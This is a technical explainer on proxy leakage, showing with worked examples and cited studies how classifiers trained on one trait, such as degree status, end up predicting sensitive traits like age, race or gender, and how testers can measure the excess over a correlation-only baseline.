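# Proxy leakage: how a classifier trained on one personal trait comes to predict another

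## What proxy leakage is

A classifier is a program that sorts people or things into categories. Developers usually train it on examples whose categories they already know. The trait it learns to predict is its *target attribute*, but its output often carries information about other traits too. A trait is a *sensitive attribute* if disclosing or using it could harm people, as with age, race or health. *Proxy leakage* is the ability to predict a sensitive attribute from a model built for a different target. The name comes from *proxy*, the term for a feature, label or prediction that carries information about a sensitive attribute because the two are correlated.

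In an invented population of 1,000 people, half are under 40. The younger half includes 300 people with degrees, and the older half includes only 150. A developer trains a classifier to predict whether someone holds a degree, using training data that contains no ages. Its *true positive rate*, the share of graduates it labels as graduates, is 0.8. Its *false positive rate*, the share of non-graduates it wrongly labels as graduates, is 0.2. In this first version of the example, both rates are the same in the two age groups.

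| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a degree | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Holds no degree | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| Classifier's output: "degree" | 280 | 190 | 470 |
| Classifier's output: "no degree" | 220 | 310 | 530 |

Nobody gave the model an age, but its output can also be read as a prediction of age, with "degree" meaning under 40 and "no degree" meaning 40 or over. These predictions are right for 280 of the younger people and 310 of the older ones, or 590 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 for a coin flip.

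Testers often express the same thing as an *AUC* (area under the curve). For "under 40", this is the chance that a randomly chosen person under 40 has a higher score than a randomly chosen person aged 40 or over, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The degree classifier has an AUC of 0.80 for degrees and 0.59 for "under 40". A value below 0.5 also carries information, since it means the score ranks people the wrong way round.

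A classifier with an AUC of 0.59 for age would be a poor age detector, but the result is worth studying because the AUC alone does not show what produced it. In this example, the correlation between age and education accounts for all of it, because the error rates are set to be equal in both age groups. In a real model the error rates may well differ between the groups, and then something besides the correlation also affects the AUC.

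### Why age and education go together, and when they don't

Education varies with age for two reasons, which have opposite effects. Later generations study longer. In the EU, 44.8% of people aged 25 to 34 had completed tertiary education in 2025, up from 27.2% of the same age group in 2005, according to The Brussels Times' *Women lead rise in EU degrees, nearing 2030 target early* (2026). But the youngest adults have not had time to finish their studies.

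The correlation between age and education depends on who is in the sample. Eurostat's *Educational attainment statistics* (2025) reports that 39.8% of people aged 25 to 54 have a tertiary education, compared with 23.9% of those aged 55 to 74. The gap is smaller in the United States. Counts for 2025 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics work out to 43% with at least a bachelor's degree among people aged 25 to 54, and 35% among those 55 and over. Only 11% of people aged 16 to 24 have one. Including them in the younger group lowers its share to 36%, so the correlation nearly disappears when the sample starts at age 16 instead of 25.

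The correlation between age and holding a degree reverses among students on a campus, where older students are more likely to have one. Iowa State University's *Enrollment by Age* lists 5,834 undergraduates and 16 graduate students aged 20 in the fall of 2025, compared with 177 undergraduates and 316 graduate students aged 25. Graduate students normally hold a first degree already. If a degree classifier leaked age only through the degree itself, its ranking of people by age would reverse on a campus too.

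The invented population, with 60% graduates on one side of 40 and 30% on the other, exaggerates the real gap to keep the numbers round. The US Census Bureau (2025) found that 42.8% of people aged 25 to 39 had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 41.5% of those aged 40 to 54 and 34.2% of those aged 55 and over. Splitting these adults at 40 therefore gives a gap of less than nine percentage points. The gap can also change over time. According to the OECD's *To what level have adults studied?*, tertiary attainment among young adults in OECD countries rose by about one percentage point a year from 2000 to 2021 and has risen by only 0.3 points a year since. This slower rise should eventually narrow the gap between neighbouring generations.

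### Three routes from one trait to another

The target label itself can reveal the other trait. In the example, someone who knew only each person's true degree status could guess "under 40" for every graduate and "40 or over" for everyone else, and would be right 650 times in 1,000. Guessing from the classifier's output is right only 590 times because the classifier gets some people's degree status wrong. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call the leakage from the true label the task's *fundamental leakage*, since anyone who wants the label has to accept it.

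Leakage can also occur through input features that are relevant to both traits. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) gives the example of a bank that assesses a loan application without regard to gender, where the applicant's employment history lists "nurse". The bank needs the employment history to judge the loan, but the word "nurse" also makes it very likely that the applicant is a woman.

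Suppose the degree classifier reads CVs and gives a higher score to those that mention a student loan. Such a mention is good evidence of a degree, but suppose it is also more common among younger graduates, so that the classifier catches 90% of graduates under 40 and only 60% of older ones. The true positive rate over all 450 graduates is still 0.8, and the false positive rate can stay at 0.2 in both age groups, so a developer who checked only the overall figures would see no change. Yet the output now gives the right age group for 650 people instead of 590. The extra 60 come from a difference in scores between younger and older people *with the same degree status*, not from the correlation between age and degrees, so a tester has to look for that difference.

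The remaining possibility is that the model encodes separate signals of the second trait that it does not obviously need to predict the target. Song and Shmatikov (2019) give evidence of this in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a small neural network to predict gender from a set of over 23,000 face photographs, then trained a second model to predict race from the numbers the network computes just before its answer. The second model was right 62% of the time, while always guessing the most common race would have been right 43% of the time.

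Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in those photographs. Song and Shmatikov measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and got 0.035. For comparison, V is 0.30 for age and degrees in the invented population. They also retrained the gender network on faces of a single race, so that race did not vary in the training data and could not correlate with anything. They could still infer race on a mixed set of test faces with between 61% and 62% accuracy, whichever race the training faces belonged to.

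That is strong evidence against an explanation by correlated labels. It is weaker evidence that the network *learned* race, because race is visible in the pixels and some of that information may simply have passed through the network. A comparison with guessing cannot distinguish the two, so a tester also needs to know how well the raw input predicts race without the network. A separate signal for race is also hard to distinguish from shared features. A face shape or skin texture that helps to tell men from women may differ between races too, in which case the "separate" signal also helped the network predict the target.

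### Outputs and representations

The face experiment examined the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, which the degree example left out. Song and Shmatikov describe a model as an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called the *representation*, followed by a final classifier, which turns the representation into the output. The output is computed only from the representation, so the representation reveals everything about a person that the output does, and it can reveal far more.

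In another experiment, they trained a gender classifier on 74,000 photographs of 500 people and then tried to infer which of the 500 a photograph showed. The classifier's answer, "man" or "woman", allows at most two different guesses, one for each answer. The most common person appeared in only 1.4% of the photographs, so guesses based on that answer alone could be right at most about 3% of the time. A second model, given the 64 numbers in the classifier's last internal layer, named the right person 34% of the time.

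"The model leaks age" can mean two different things. A *direct transfer test* scores the model's unchanged output against age and shows what a recipient of the output could learn. A *frozen-feature test* trains a new output layer for age on the fixed representation and shows what someone with access to the model's internals could learn. A service provider may have this access by design, because some services run the encoder on a user's phone and send only the representation to a server, partly in the hope of protecting privacy. Song and Shmatikov inferred race and identity from this kind of representation.

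Stadler and colleagues proved that when the input never determines the true label with certainty, any representation useful for the task also reveals more about some attribute than the label itself does. Good design therefore cannot limit such a representation to the target alone. The theorem guarantees only that such an attribute exists, so measurement is needed to tell whether it is age or something nobody cares about.

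### Why deleting the column is not enough

Researchers first met this problem in credit and hiring data. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, showed that deleting the sensitive column, the obvious way to prevent discrimination, fails when other background knowledge is available. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's extended version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, has an example that is easy to work through by hand.

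Suppose a lender's records don't include race, but show that 95% of applicants from one New York neighbourhood get a bad credit rating, compared with 25% across the city. According to census data, 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Out of every 100 applicants from there, then, 80 are black and five avoid a bad rating. Even if all five are black, 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 94%, get a bad rating, which is at least 3.7 times the city's rate. The neighbourhood code stands in for race, as it did in *redlining*, the practice of refusing credit to whole districts.

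Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, named the general phenomenon *redundant encodings*, a term that is still used. Membership in a protected group can be recovered from other data, so the column that states it openly is redundant. In one of their examples, a single label encodes both age and education. An advertising network assigned each visitor to a website to one of 66 market segments, and a credit card company used the segment to decide which card to show. The segment "White Picket Fences" meant, among other things, people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education, so a company that had only the segment name also had an age range.

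Machine learning makes the encodings harder to spot, because the information may lie in a combination of columns, none of which looks suspicious. Song and Shmatikov worked with the medical records of more than 55,000 patients, reduced to 112 yes-or-no features with age removed. They trained a network to predict whether a patient's score on the Charlson index, an estimate of mortality, was above zero. From the network's representation, they could identify which of nine age bands a patient belonged to 33% of the time, compared with 16% by guessing. Part of this must come from the label, since older patients tend to be sicker. Song and Shmatikov say generally that the attributes they recovered have no statistical correlation with the labels, but in this case they report a Cramér's V of 0.149, which is small but clearly not zero. We can't tell from the raw accuracy how much of the 33% the label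 accounts for.

### What a tester has to find out

A leakage figure means little until one knows what to compare it with. In the invented population an AUC of 0.59 for age is just what the correlation predicts. Run a classifier with the same error rates on Americans aged 16 and over, split at 55, and the correlation alone would give about 0.502; an AUC of 0.59 there would need another explanation. Hence the order of the questions:

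1. How strongly do the target and the sensitive attribute go together in the sample under test, as opposed to the training data or the national statistics?
2. How well would a classifier with these error rates predict the sensitive attribute if its output told nothing more about that attribute once the target was known? This is the *correlation-only prediction*.
3. How well does the model actually predict the sensitive attribute, from its output and, separately, from its representation? And how well do simple features of the raw input predict it without the model?
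4. If the model does better than the correlation allows, does its advantage survive in data where the correlation is absent or reversed?
5. Does the information change the model's output, or does it merely sit in the representation?
6. Whom could the leakage harm, through disclosure or through a decision, and what would it cost to reduce it?

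## Working out how much leakage the correlation alone predicts

A tester can calculate the correlation-only prediction before scoring anything against age. The calculation uses the share of people with degrees in each age group and the classifier's accuracy at predicting degrees. It also assumes that, among people with the same degree status, the classifier's output is unrelated to age. If a measured result is far from the prediction, either the assumption is false or one of the inputs is wrong.

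### What the true label gives away

The simplest case is a classifier that makes no mistakes. Its output is the true label, so what it gives away is the fundamental leakage: in the invented population, 65% correct guesses about age, compared with 50% without the label. Stadler and colleagues express the benefit as a *gain*, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the best possible success rate with the label and the best without it:

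gain = log₂ (0.65 / 0.50) = 0.38 bits

The gain is zero if the label doesn't help and one bit if it doubles the success rate. With two groups of equal size, that is an increase from 50% to 100%.

In a lopsided sample, however, the gain can be zero even when the two traits are related. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 people are under 40, and that 60% of them and 30% of the older people hold degrees, as before. Now most non-graduates are young too (320 out of 460), so the best guess is "under 40" for everybody. That guess is right 80% of the time with or without the label, so the gain is zero, even though a younger person is twice as likely to hold a degree.

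Stadler and colleagues measured how well one real label predicts another in LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no labels for traits such as "smiling". They picked 12 labels and paired them, with one as the target and another as the sensitive attribute. Their program guessed the sensitive attribute from the target label, without using the photographs. It counted how often each sensitive value occurred with each target value in a fifth of the dataset, then always guessed the more common sensitive value for a given target value.

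As expected, strongly correlated pairs leaked the most. The labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of -0.31, which improved the program's guesses about who was male, though Stadler and colleagues call the improvement small. A correlation of nearly the same strength, 0.30, gives 0.38 bits in the invented population, where the age groups are equal in size, so an uneven split between men and women may have limited the gain in the photographs. Stadler and colleagues worry that someone who lets a service rate their attractiveness doesn't expect to disclose their gender as well. No provider could list every attribute that a label gives away, so they suggest providers measure leakage for the most sensitive attributes and tell users the result.

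### From a perfect label to an imperfect classifier

A real classifier gets some people's degree status wrong, and under the assumption those mistakes dilute what its output reveals about age. Of the younger people, 60% hold a degree and the classifier labels 80% of those as graduates. It also labels 20% of the remaining 40% as graduates. The same sum for the older people starts from 30%:

- under 40: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56
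- 40 or over: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that, in general, the gap between the groups' positive rates equals the difference between the true and false positive rates, multiplied by the difference in degree rates. Here that is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With age groups of equal size, the share of correct age guesses is 50% plus half the gap, or 59%.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same rule to find out when a classifier can select equal shares of two groups and also have the same error rates in both. Fairness researchers call the second condition *equalized odds*, and for a yes-or-no output it is exactly the assumption behind the correlation-only prediction. The rule shows that a classifier can meet both conditions only if the two groups have the same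 base rate or the classifier is no better than chance.

In their example, a bank wants to predict which mortgage applicants will repay on time, and 10% of the younger applicants do, compared with 33% of the older ones. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups selects 34% of the younger applicants and 43% of the older ones, so the correlation between age and repayment predicts a nine-point gap in selection rates.

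In another version of the example, the bank selects 30% of each group, so its decisions don't help predict age. The selection rates are equal only because the false positive rate is 26% for the younger applicants and 10% for the others. The correlation, combined with the error rates for all applicants together, would predict a 13-point gap in selection rates. So a model can also leak *less* than the correlation predicts, and this too is evidence that its errors depend on age.

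The prediction for an imperfect classifier matters because fundamental leakage is too high a baseline. The CV classifier that favours mentions of student loans lets someone guess age correctly 65% of the time, six percentage points more than the correlation predicts. That equals the fundamental leakage, so a tester who compared the classifier only with the perfect label would miss the excess.

### Scores instead of yes-or-no answers

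Many classifiers output a score, which carries more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the degree classifier's scores have an AUC of 0.90 for predicting degrees. To find their AUC for "under 40", one can take every pair of a younger and an older person and group the pairs by who in each pair has a degree.

| Who holds a degree | Share of pairs | Chance that the younger person scores higher |
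|---|---|---|
| Only the younger person | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Only the older person | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Both or neither | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The 0.50 in the last row is the assumption at work: if two people have the same degree status, their ages don't affect who scores higher. Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.62. With any other AUC for degrees, the sum comes to

AUC for age = 0.5 + (AUC for degree - 0.5) × 0.3

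where 0.3 is again the difference in degree rates.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved an equivalent rule while studying how to train classifiers on faulty labels. Their rule applies here because age group can be treated as a very inaccurate label for holding a degree: 40% of the "positives" have no degree and 30% of the "negatives" have one. The share of younger people in the sample doesn't appear in the rule, so the AUC doesn't have the problem that reduced the gain to zero in the lopsided population. The rule also means that, under the assumption, anything that improves a classifier's ranking by degree in this population also slightly improves its ranking by age.

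Even a perfect degree classifier reaches an AUC of only 0.65 for age, so an observed AUC of 0.75 can't come from the degree label alone. If the classifier ranked every graduate above every non-graduate, the first row of the table would contribute 0.42 and the second nothing. The remaining 0.33 would have to come from pairs with the same degree status, so the younger person would need the higher score in about 72% of those pairs instead of half. A tester can check this by computing the AUC for age separately among graduates and non-graduates, which should both be 0.5 if the assumption holds.

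### When a model predicts many labels at once

The rules above apply to a single yes-or-no target. A model that lists all the objects in a photograph has no single true positive rate, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, estimated the benchmark by simulation. They flipped some of the true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model, measured by the F1 score, which counts both missed objects and false alarms. Then they trained one program to guess gender from the damaged labels and another to guess it from the model's outputs. The data for both programs had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

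| Correct guesses of gender from | COCO (objects) | imSitu (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| True labels damaged to match the model's accuracy | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| The model's outputs | 70.5% | 76.9% |

Matching the accuracy makes the measured gap much larger. On the COCO photographs, leakage from the model's outputs is less than three points higher than leakage from the true labels, but ten points higher than leakage from the damaged labels.

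The larger figure is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues gave one guessing program the model's raw scores and the other only yes-or-no labels. Scores reveal more even when the correlation is the only source of leakage. In the running example, yes-or-no answers give an AUC of 0.59 for age, while scores can give 0.62. The comparison with the true labels avoids this problem, because outputs that depend on gender only through the labels can't reveal more about gender than the labels do. On that stricter test, the models' outputs still reveal more than the labels, by 2.7 points on COCO and 8.7 on imSitu, which is good evidence that the recorded labels don't account for all of the leakage.

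A later paper, *DPA* (2024), says this method works even on data where gender is balanced across the labels, unlike measures that count how often a label and a gender occur together. The paper proposes a replacement partly because the method can't identify the direction in which a model amplifies a bias.

### Traits measured on a scale

The natural measure for age in years and years of education is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from -1 to 1. Suppose a model's score has a correlation of 0.8 with years of education, which has a correlation of 0.3 with youth (age with its sign reversed). The score need not go up with youth, even though both correlations are positive.

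The reason becomes clear if one splits each variable into a part that follows education in a straight line and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with education. The correlation between score and youth is then

0.8 × 0.3 + √(1 - 0.8²) × √(1 - 0.3²) × (correlation between the leftovers)

If the leftovers are uncorrelated, only the product remains, so the correlation-only prediction for continuous traits is 0.24. But the leftovers could have any correlation from -1 to 1, and the two square roots multiply to 0.57, so the result can lie anywhere from about -0.33 to 0.81. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves these bounds and shows that both can be reached.

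*Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022) reaches the same conclusion in finance: one can choose two of the three correlations freely, but the third must then fall within an interval. Three numbers picked at random between -1 and 1 can be the correlations among three variables only about 62% of the time. Testers can therefore easily check their inputs, because if the three correlations in a leakage report are impossible together, they can't all come from the same people.

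Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only when their squares add up to more than 1. The score's correlation with education is 0.8, so the correlation between education and youth would have to be above 0.6, far stronger than the 0.3 here. The LessWrong post also gives a reason to use the product of the two correlations as a default estimate of the third. If the three variables are in a certain sense generic, and only the two correlations are known, the third equals the product on average. This is a reasonable first guess for unfamiliar data, but it is of little use for a particular model, because its developers chose the inputs and training data for a purpose.

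The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the correlation between the leftovers. If the measured correlation between score and youth is 0.45, it exceeds the product by 0.21, and dividing that excess by 0.57 gives 0.37. In that case, something other than a straight-line dependence on education links the score to age.

The product rule can fail even when the score carries no signal separate from education. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014) show in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* that the average score must also rise with education in a straight line. The rule can therefore fail badly with three levels of education, but it holds exactly with two, such as "degree" and "no degree", because two points always make a line.

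In one of their examples, put in terms of age and education, every younger person has a first degree, while 60% of older people have no degree and 40% have a postgraduate one. Counting the levels as 0, 1 and 2, the younger group is slightly more educated on average, at 1 compared with 0.8. A classifier that ignores age outputs "yes" for 90% of people with postgraduate degrees and 10% of everyone else, which works out to 10% of the younger people and 42% of the older ones. Being younger is correlated with having more education, and having more education is correlated with getting a "yes", but older people are still more likely to get a "yes".

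Jiang and colleagues also prove that two conditions together guarantee the direction of the leakage. First, for every level of education, the share of people at or above that level must be at least as large among younger people as among older people. Second, the average score must never fall as education rises. Younger people's average score is then at least as high as older people's. Real data may well break the first condition, because people in their early twenties have had time for a first degree but seldom for a doctorate.

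### Coarse categories

As the three-level example suggests, the easiest mistake to make with the benchmark is to measure a trait too crudely. "Holds a degree" leaves out differences in education that a classifier may respond to.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 younger non-graduates in the invented population, and 50 of the 350 older ones, went to college without finishing. Their CVs look rather like graduates' CVs, so the classifier labels 60% of them as graduates, compared with 5% of the non-graduates who never went. There are then 90 + 20 = 110 false positives among the 550 non-graduates, so the overall false positive rate is still 0.2. The true positive rate is still 0.8 in both age groups. A tester who knows only who holds a degree will again predict 59%.

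But the classifier now labels 305 of the younger people and 165 of the older ones as graduates, so if we read its output as a guess about age, it is right for 640 people out of 1,000. The classifier treats younger and older people with the same education identically, so the five extra points are not evidence of a separate age signal.

The tester can correct this by redoing the calculation with finer levels. For each age group, the tester multiplies the share of people at each level by the classifier's positive rate at that level, then adds up the results. With three levels this gives 64%, which matches the observed figure. The fundamental leakage rises too, from 65% to 70%, because the finer label predicts age better.

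The same problem arises in studies that try to control for a background variable. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, explain that cutting a continuous variable into categories adds measurement error even where there was none. The only exception is when the true relationship is a series of steps at exactly the chosen cut-points, which is unlikely. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* calls categorization "an extreme form of measurement error" and gives a formula for its effect. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, a split at the median has a correlation of 0.80 with the original trait, and a split between the top tenth and everyone else has a correlation of 0.58.

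Splitting *age* into two groups doesn't cause this problem, because if the output is unrelated to exact age among people with the same education, it is also unrelated to whether they are over 40.

There is no purely statistical way to decide how detailed the education measure should be. A tester could count graduation year as a detail of education, and it would explain away nearly all of the age leakage among graduates, because it is almost a record of their age. The benchmark always gives the leakage that a *particular* measure of the target can account for, so a tester should choose the measure before seeing the results. Years of schooling or highest qualification seem defensible as measures of education, while graduation year looks more like a proxy for age.

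### Wrong labels

Errors in the degree records have a similar effect. Suppose the records are wrong for one person in ten, regardless of age or true degree status. The recorded degree rates are then 58% and 34%, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24. The classifier also seems worse than it is, because some of its correct answers now count as mistakes. Its true positive rate appears to be 0.73 and its false positive rate 0.25. The tester predicts from these figures that the output will give the right age group for 557 people, but the actual number is 590.

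Splitting the data by recorded status doesn't help either. Of the younger people with a recorded degree, 93% really have one, compared with 79% of the older people. The classifier responds to the real degrees, so it labels 76% of the younger group and 68% of the older group as graduates. The tester can't distinguish this from a classifier that favours the young.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that controlling for a rough measure of a confounder can be badly misleading. In its simulated summer of 120 days, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths have a correlation of 0.49, entirely because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to -0.02. Controlling instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, and a researcher might conclude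 that ice cream sales are linked to drowning independently of the heat. Over 10,000 runs of the simulation, 92% produced such a false finding.

More data makes the problem worse, because a larger sample lets the researcher detect the false remainder with greater confidence. In one calculation, with 30,000 people, weak correlations of 0.2 and measurements that meet psychologists' usual standards, a researcher would find a non-existent effect 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Leakage tests often use tens of thousands of records, so a small but "highly significant" excess over the benchmark is weak evidence unless the tester knows how accurate the labels are.

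Random errors like those in the degree example make the benchmark too low. But Yu and colleagues warn that when errors are related to other variables, nobody can predict their effect without knowing how they are related. For example, older people's degrees might well be missing from digital records more often than younger people's, which would exaggerate the difference in degree rates and could make the benchmark too high.

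### The wrong population

The difference in degree rates has to be measured among the people in the test. Suppose a tester had no education data for the invented population and instead used the gap of roughly nine percentage points between American adults under and over 40. The predicted AUC for age would be 0.54 instead of 0.62, and a classifier whose age leakage came entirely from the correlation would appear to have a separate age signal.

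On a campus, the prediction changes direction. Among the Iowa State students described earlier, the share in graduate school is 64 points higher at 25 than at 20, so the correlation alone predicts that a degree classifier with an AUC of 0.90 will have an AUC of about 0.24 for picking out the 20-year-olds. A tester who expected 0.62 might mistake this result for a failure.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of sample matters. They made smaller versions of the COCO dataset in which men and women appeared with each object in more similar numbers. In the most balanced version, gender could be predicted correctly from the true labels 53% of the time, compared with 68% in the full dataset. Gender could be predicted correctly 63% of the time from the outputs of a model trained and tested on that version. That is about ten points above the correct benchmark of 53%, an excess that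 a comparison with the full dataset's 68% would hide.

The classifier's error rates must also come from the test population, since a model that classifies 80% of graduates correctly in one country may do much worse in another. Stadler and colleagues avoided this problem by counting their label frequencies in a random part of the dataset they used for everything else.

Even with the right population, the benchmark is only an estimate. With 500 people in each age group, the 95% margin of error on the 30-point difference in degree rates is about six points either way. If the scores have an AUC of 0.90 for degrees, the predicted AUC for age could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.64. The measured AUC for age also has a margin of error, so in a sample of this size a result of 0.65 would not be good evidence of a separate signal, but 0.75 would be.

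## Running the transfer experiment

A tester can check a degree classifier for information about age in three ways: score its existing output against age, train a new output layer to predict age from its frozen representation, or retrain the whole network to predict age. Researchers call all three "transfer", but a high score means something different in each, and retraining the whole network may reveal little about the original classifier.

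### Scoring the unchanged output

The direct transfer test involves no training, so it is quick:

1. Find people whose degree status and age are both on record, and whose data the developers didn't use to train the classifier.
2. Run the classifier on them and keep its scores as well as its yes-or-no answers.
3. Compute the scores' AUC for degrees and their AUC for "under 40".
4. Work out the correlation-only prediction from the same people and subtract it from the AUC for age.
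5. Compute the AUC for age separately among graduates and among non-graduates.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for every figure.

The classifier has to be tested on people it wasn't trained on, because a network may fit its training examples almost perfectly. Its output on those examples would be close to the true label, so its AUC for age would be closer to the 0.65 of a perfect classifier than to the 0.62 it gets on new people.

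With 500 people in each age group, a measured AUC of 0.62 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.035. For the 450 graduates alone, the margin is almost 0.06, so a result of 0.55 among graduates would be weak evidence of an age signal. Testing four times as many people would halve these margins.

The easiest way to get an interval for the difference in step 4 is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws 1,000 people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUC, the prediction and the difference. The tester does this a couple of thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance is unlikely to explain the excess, but coarse categories or wrong labels still might.

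An interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no excess. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether patients whose demographics are easy to read from a chest X-ray model are also easier to identify as part of its training data. They accepted "no association" only if the whole 95% interval for the correlation lay within 0.1 of zero. A leakage tester could likewise decide in advance that an excess AUC below 0.02 doesn't matter, and require the whole interval to fall below 0.02. With 1,000 people, the interval would probably be too wide for that even if the true excess were zero.

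### Training a new output layer

A classifier whose output leaks nothing beyond the correlation may still hold plenty of age information in its representation. The frozen-feature test looks for it there:

1. Divide the people into a training group, a tuning group and a test group, with all of a person's records in the same group.
2. Run every record through the network and save the numbers in its last internal layer.
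3. Train a new output layer to predict age from the saved numbers, without changing the rest of the network.
4. Use the tuning group to choose settings such as the length of training, then score the test group.
5. Repeat with other random divisions and report the spread.

If a person's photographs were split between the training and test groups, the new layer could "predict" race by recognising the face. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier shows why dividing by person matters, since its internal numbers were enough to identify the right person out of 500 in 34% of photographs. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used two collections averaging three and four scans per patient, and kept each patient's scans together.

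The bootstrap should resample people too. For example, if each patient had three scans that always got the same score, resampling scans instead of patients would give a confidence interval less than 60% as wide as it should be.

Information can also slip from the test group into training in less obvious ways. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) compares 49 representations from one model. To avoid this kind of leak, the researchers rescaled the numbers using averages from the training data only. They also split the data the same way for every representation, so that a lucky split couldn't favour one of them.

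The benchmark for a representation differs slightly from the one for the output. A representation may encode degree status more accurately than the output does, so the correlation between degree status and age could by itself let the new layer predict age as well as the true label does. In the invented population, that is an AUC of 0.65, or 65% correct guesses. Stadler and colleagues build this benchmark into the experiment by comparing a guesser who sees only the true label with one who sees both the label and the representation. If the label alone gives 65% correct guesses about age and the two together give 78%, the representation adds log₂(0.78 / 0.65) = 0.26 bits.

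Stadler and colleagues found that a smile detector's representation of a face photograph helped them guess whether the person was white, and that an oval-face detector's representation revealed a lot about gender. For every target they tried, the added gain for at least one other trait was larger than the network's gain at its own task. They averaged each result over five repetitions. Their comparison accounts for what the label reveals about the other trait, but not for what the photograph would reveal without any network.

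A tester also has to decide how powerful the new layer should be. According to the summary of earlier literature in *Excess Separability* (2026), a sufficiently flexible layer can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. A *linear* layer, which only weights the numbers and adds them up, does less of the computation itself.

A linear layer also memorises less than a small network. Askari and Golnari trained new layers to detect disease from the frozen representation of RAD-DINO, an X-ray model, then tried to tell from the layers' outputs which patients they had used for training. Their AUC was 0.69 for a linear layer and 0.91 for a small network with 512 internal units, although the two detected disease about equally well.

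However, a linear layer can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Someone trying to extract private information could also use a more powerful classifier, so it makes sense to include one in a privacy test, as Song and Shmatikov did with a two-layer network.

### Retraining the whole network

In *fine-tuning*, the tester replaces the output layer and trains the whole network on the new labels. The network may then predict age well, but it may have learned to do so entirely from the age labels. To measure what the degree training contributed, the tester has to train a second network from random weights on the same age data and compare the two networks' performance.

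The head start depends heavily on the amount of new data. Roberts (2018), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Popular Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Implicitly Learn*, took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, and adapted them to predict race, gender and age from police mugshots. The results below are for predicting race with one of these networks, VGG-16. Each person appears in about four photographs.

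| People in the training group | New classifier on frozen features | Whole network fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91.8% | 84.0% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 95.5% | 89.8% |
| 8,170 | 94.6% | 97.3% | 96.5% |

With 200 people, fine-tuning beats training from scratch by almost eight points. With 8,170 people the advantage is less than one point, so training on the mugshots alone can account for nearly all of the fine-tuned network's ability to predict race. A tester who saw only the 97.3% result would learn very little about the original network. The frozen features are more informative because they predict race well with 200 people and improve only slightly with more.

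The table also shows why plain accuracy is a poor measure for imbalanced data. About 77% of the mugshots are of African Americans, so the 76.3% accuracy in the top row is no better than giving the same answer every time. Several networks scored exactly 83.9% for gender, in a collection where 84% of the people are men. Roberts suspected that such networks might be labelling everyone male, and reran the experiments with resampled training data. AUC avoids this problem, and so does *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies within each group.

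Song and Shmatikov fine-tuned their networks on between 2% and 10% of the data and compared them with networks trained from scratch. Training on gender first improved race prediction by 4.7 points with the smallest amount of data, and by between 0.3 and 2.8 points with larger amounts. They write that the fine-tuned networks always did better, but in their own figures for age in the medical records, those networks did worse in three of five comparisons. Neither they nor Roberts gives margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

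### Could the correlation explain the face experiment?

Song and Shmatikov's face experiment was a frozen-feature test. Their gender classifier used 50-by-50-pixel photographs and was right 90% of the time. Using its representation, they predicted race correctly for 62% of the test faces, compared with 43% for guessing. They tested on a fifth of the photographs, which implies a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so luck in the choice of test faces can't explain the gap.

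To judge whether the correlation between gender and race could explain it, one needs to know what their Cramér's V of 0.035 means. V compares the actual counts of people with the counts one would expect if the two traits were unrelated. In the invented population, one would expect 225 graduates and 275 non-graduates in each age group, and every actual count differs from this by 75. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count and adding up gives a total called χ² (chi-squared):

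χ² = 2 × 75² / 225 + 2 × 75² / 275 = 90.9

V = √(χ² / (n × (k - 1))) = √(90.9 / 1,000) = 0.30

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of categories of whichever trait has fewer, in this case two.

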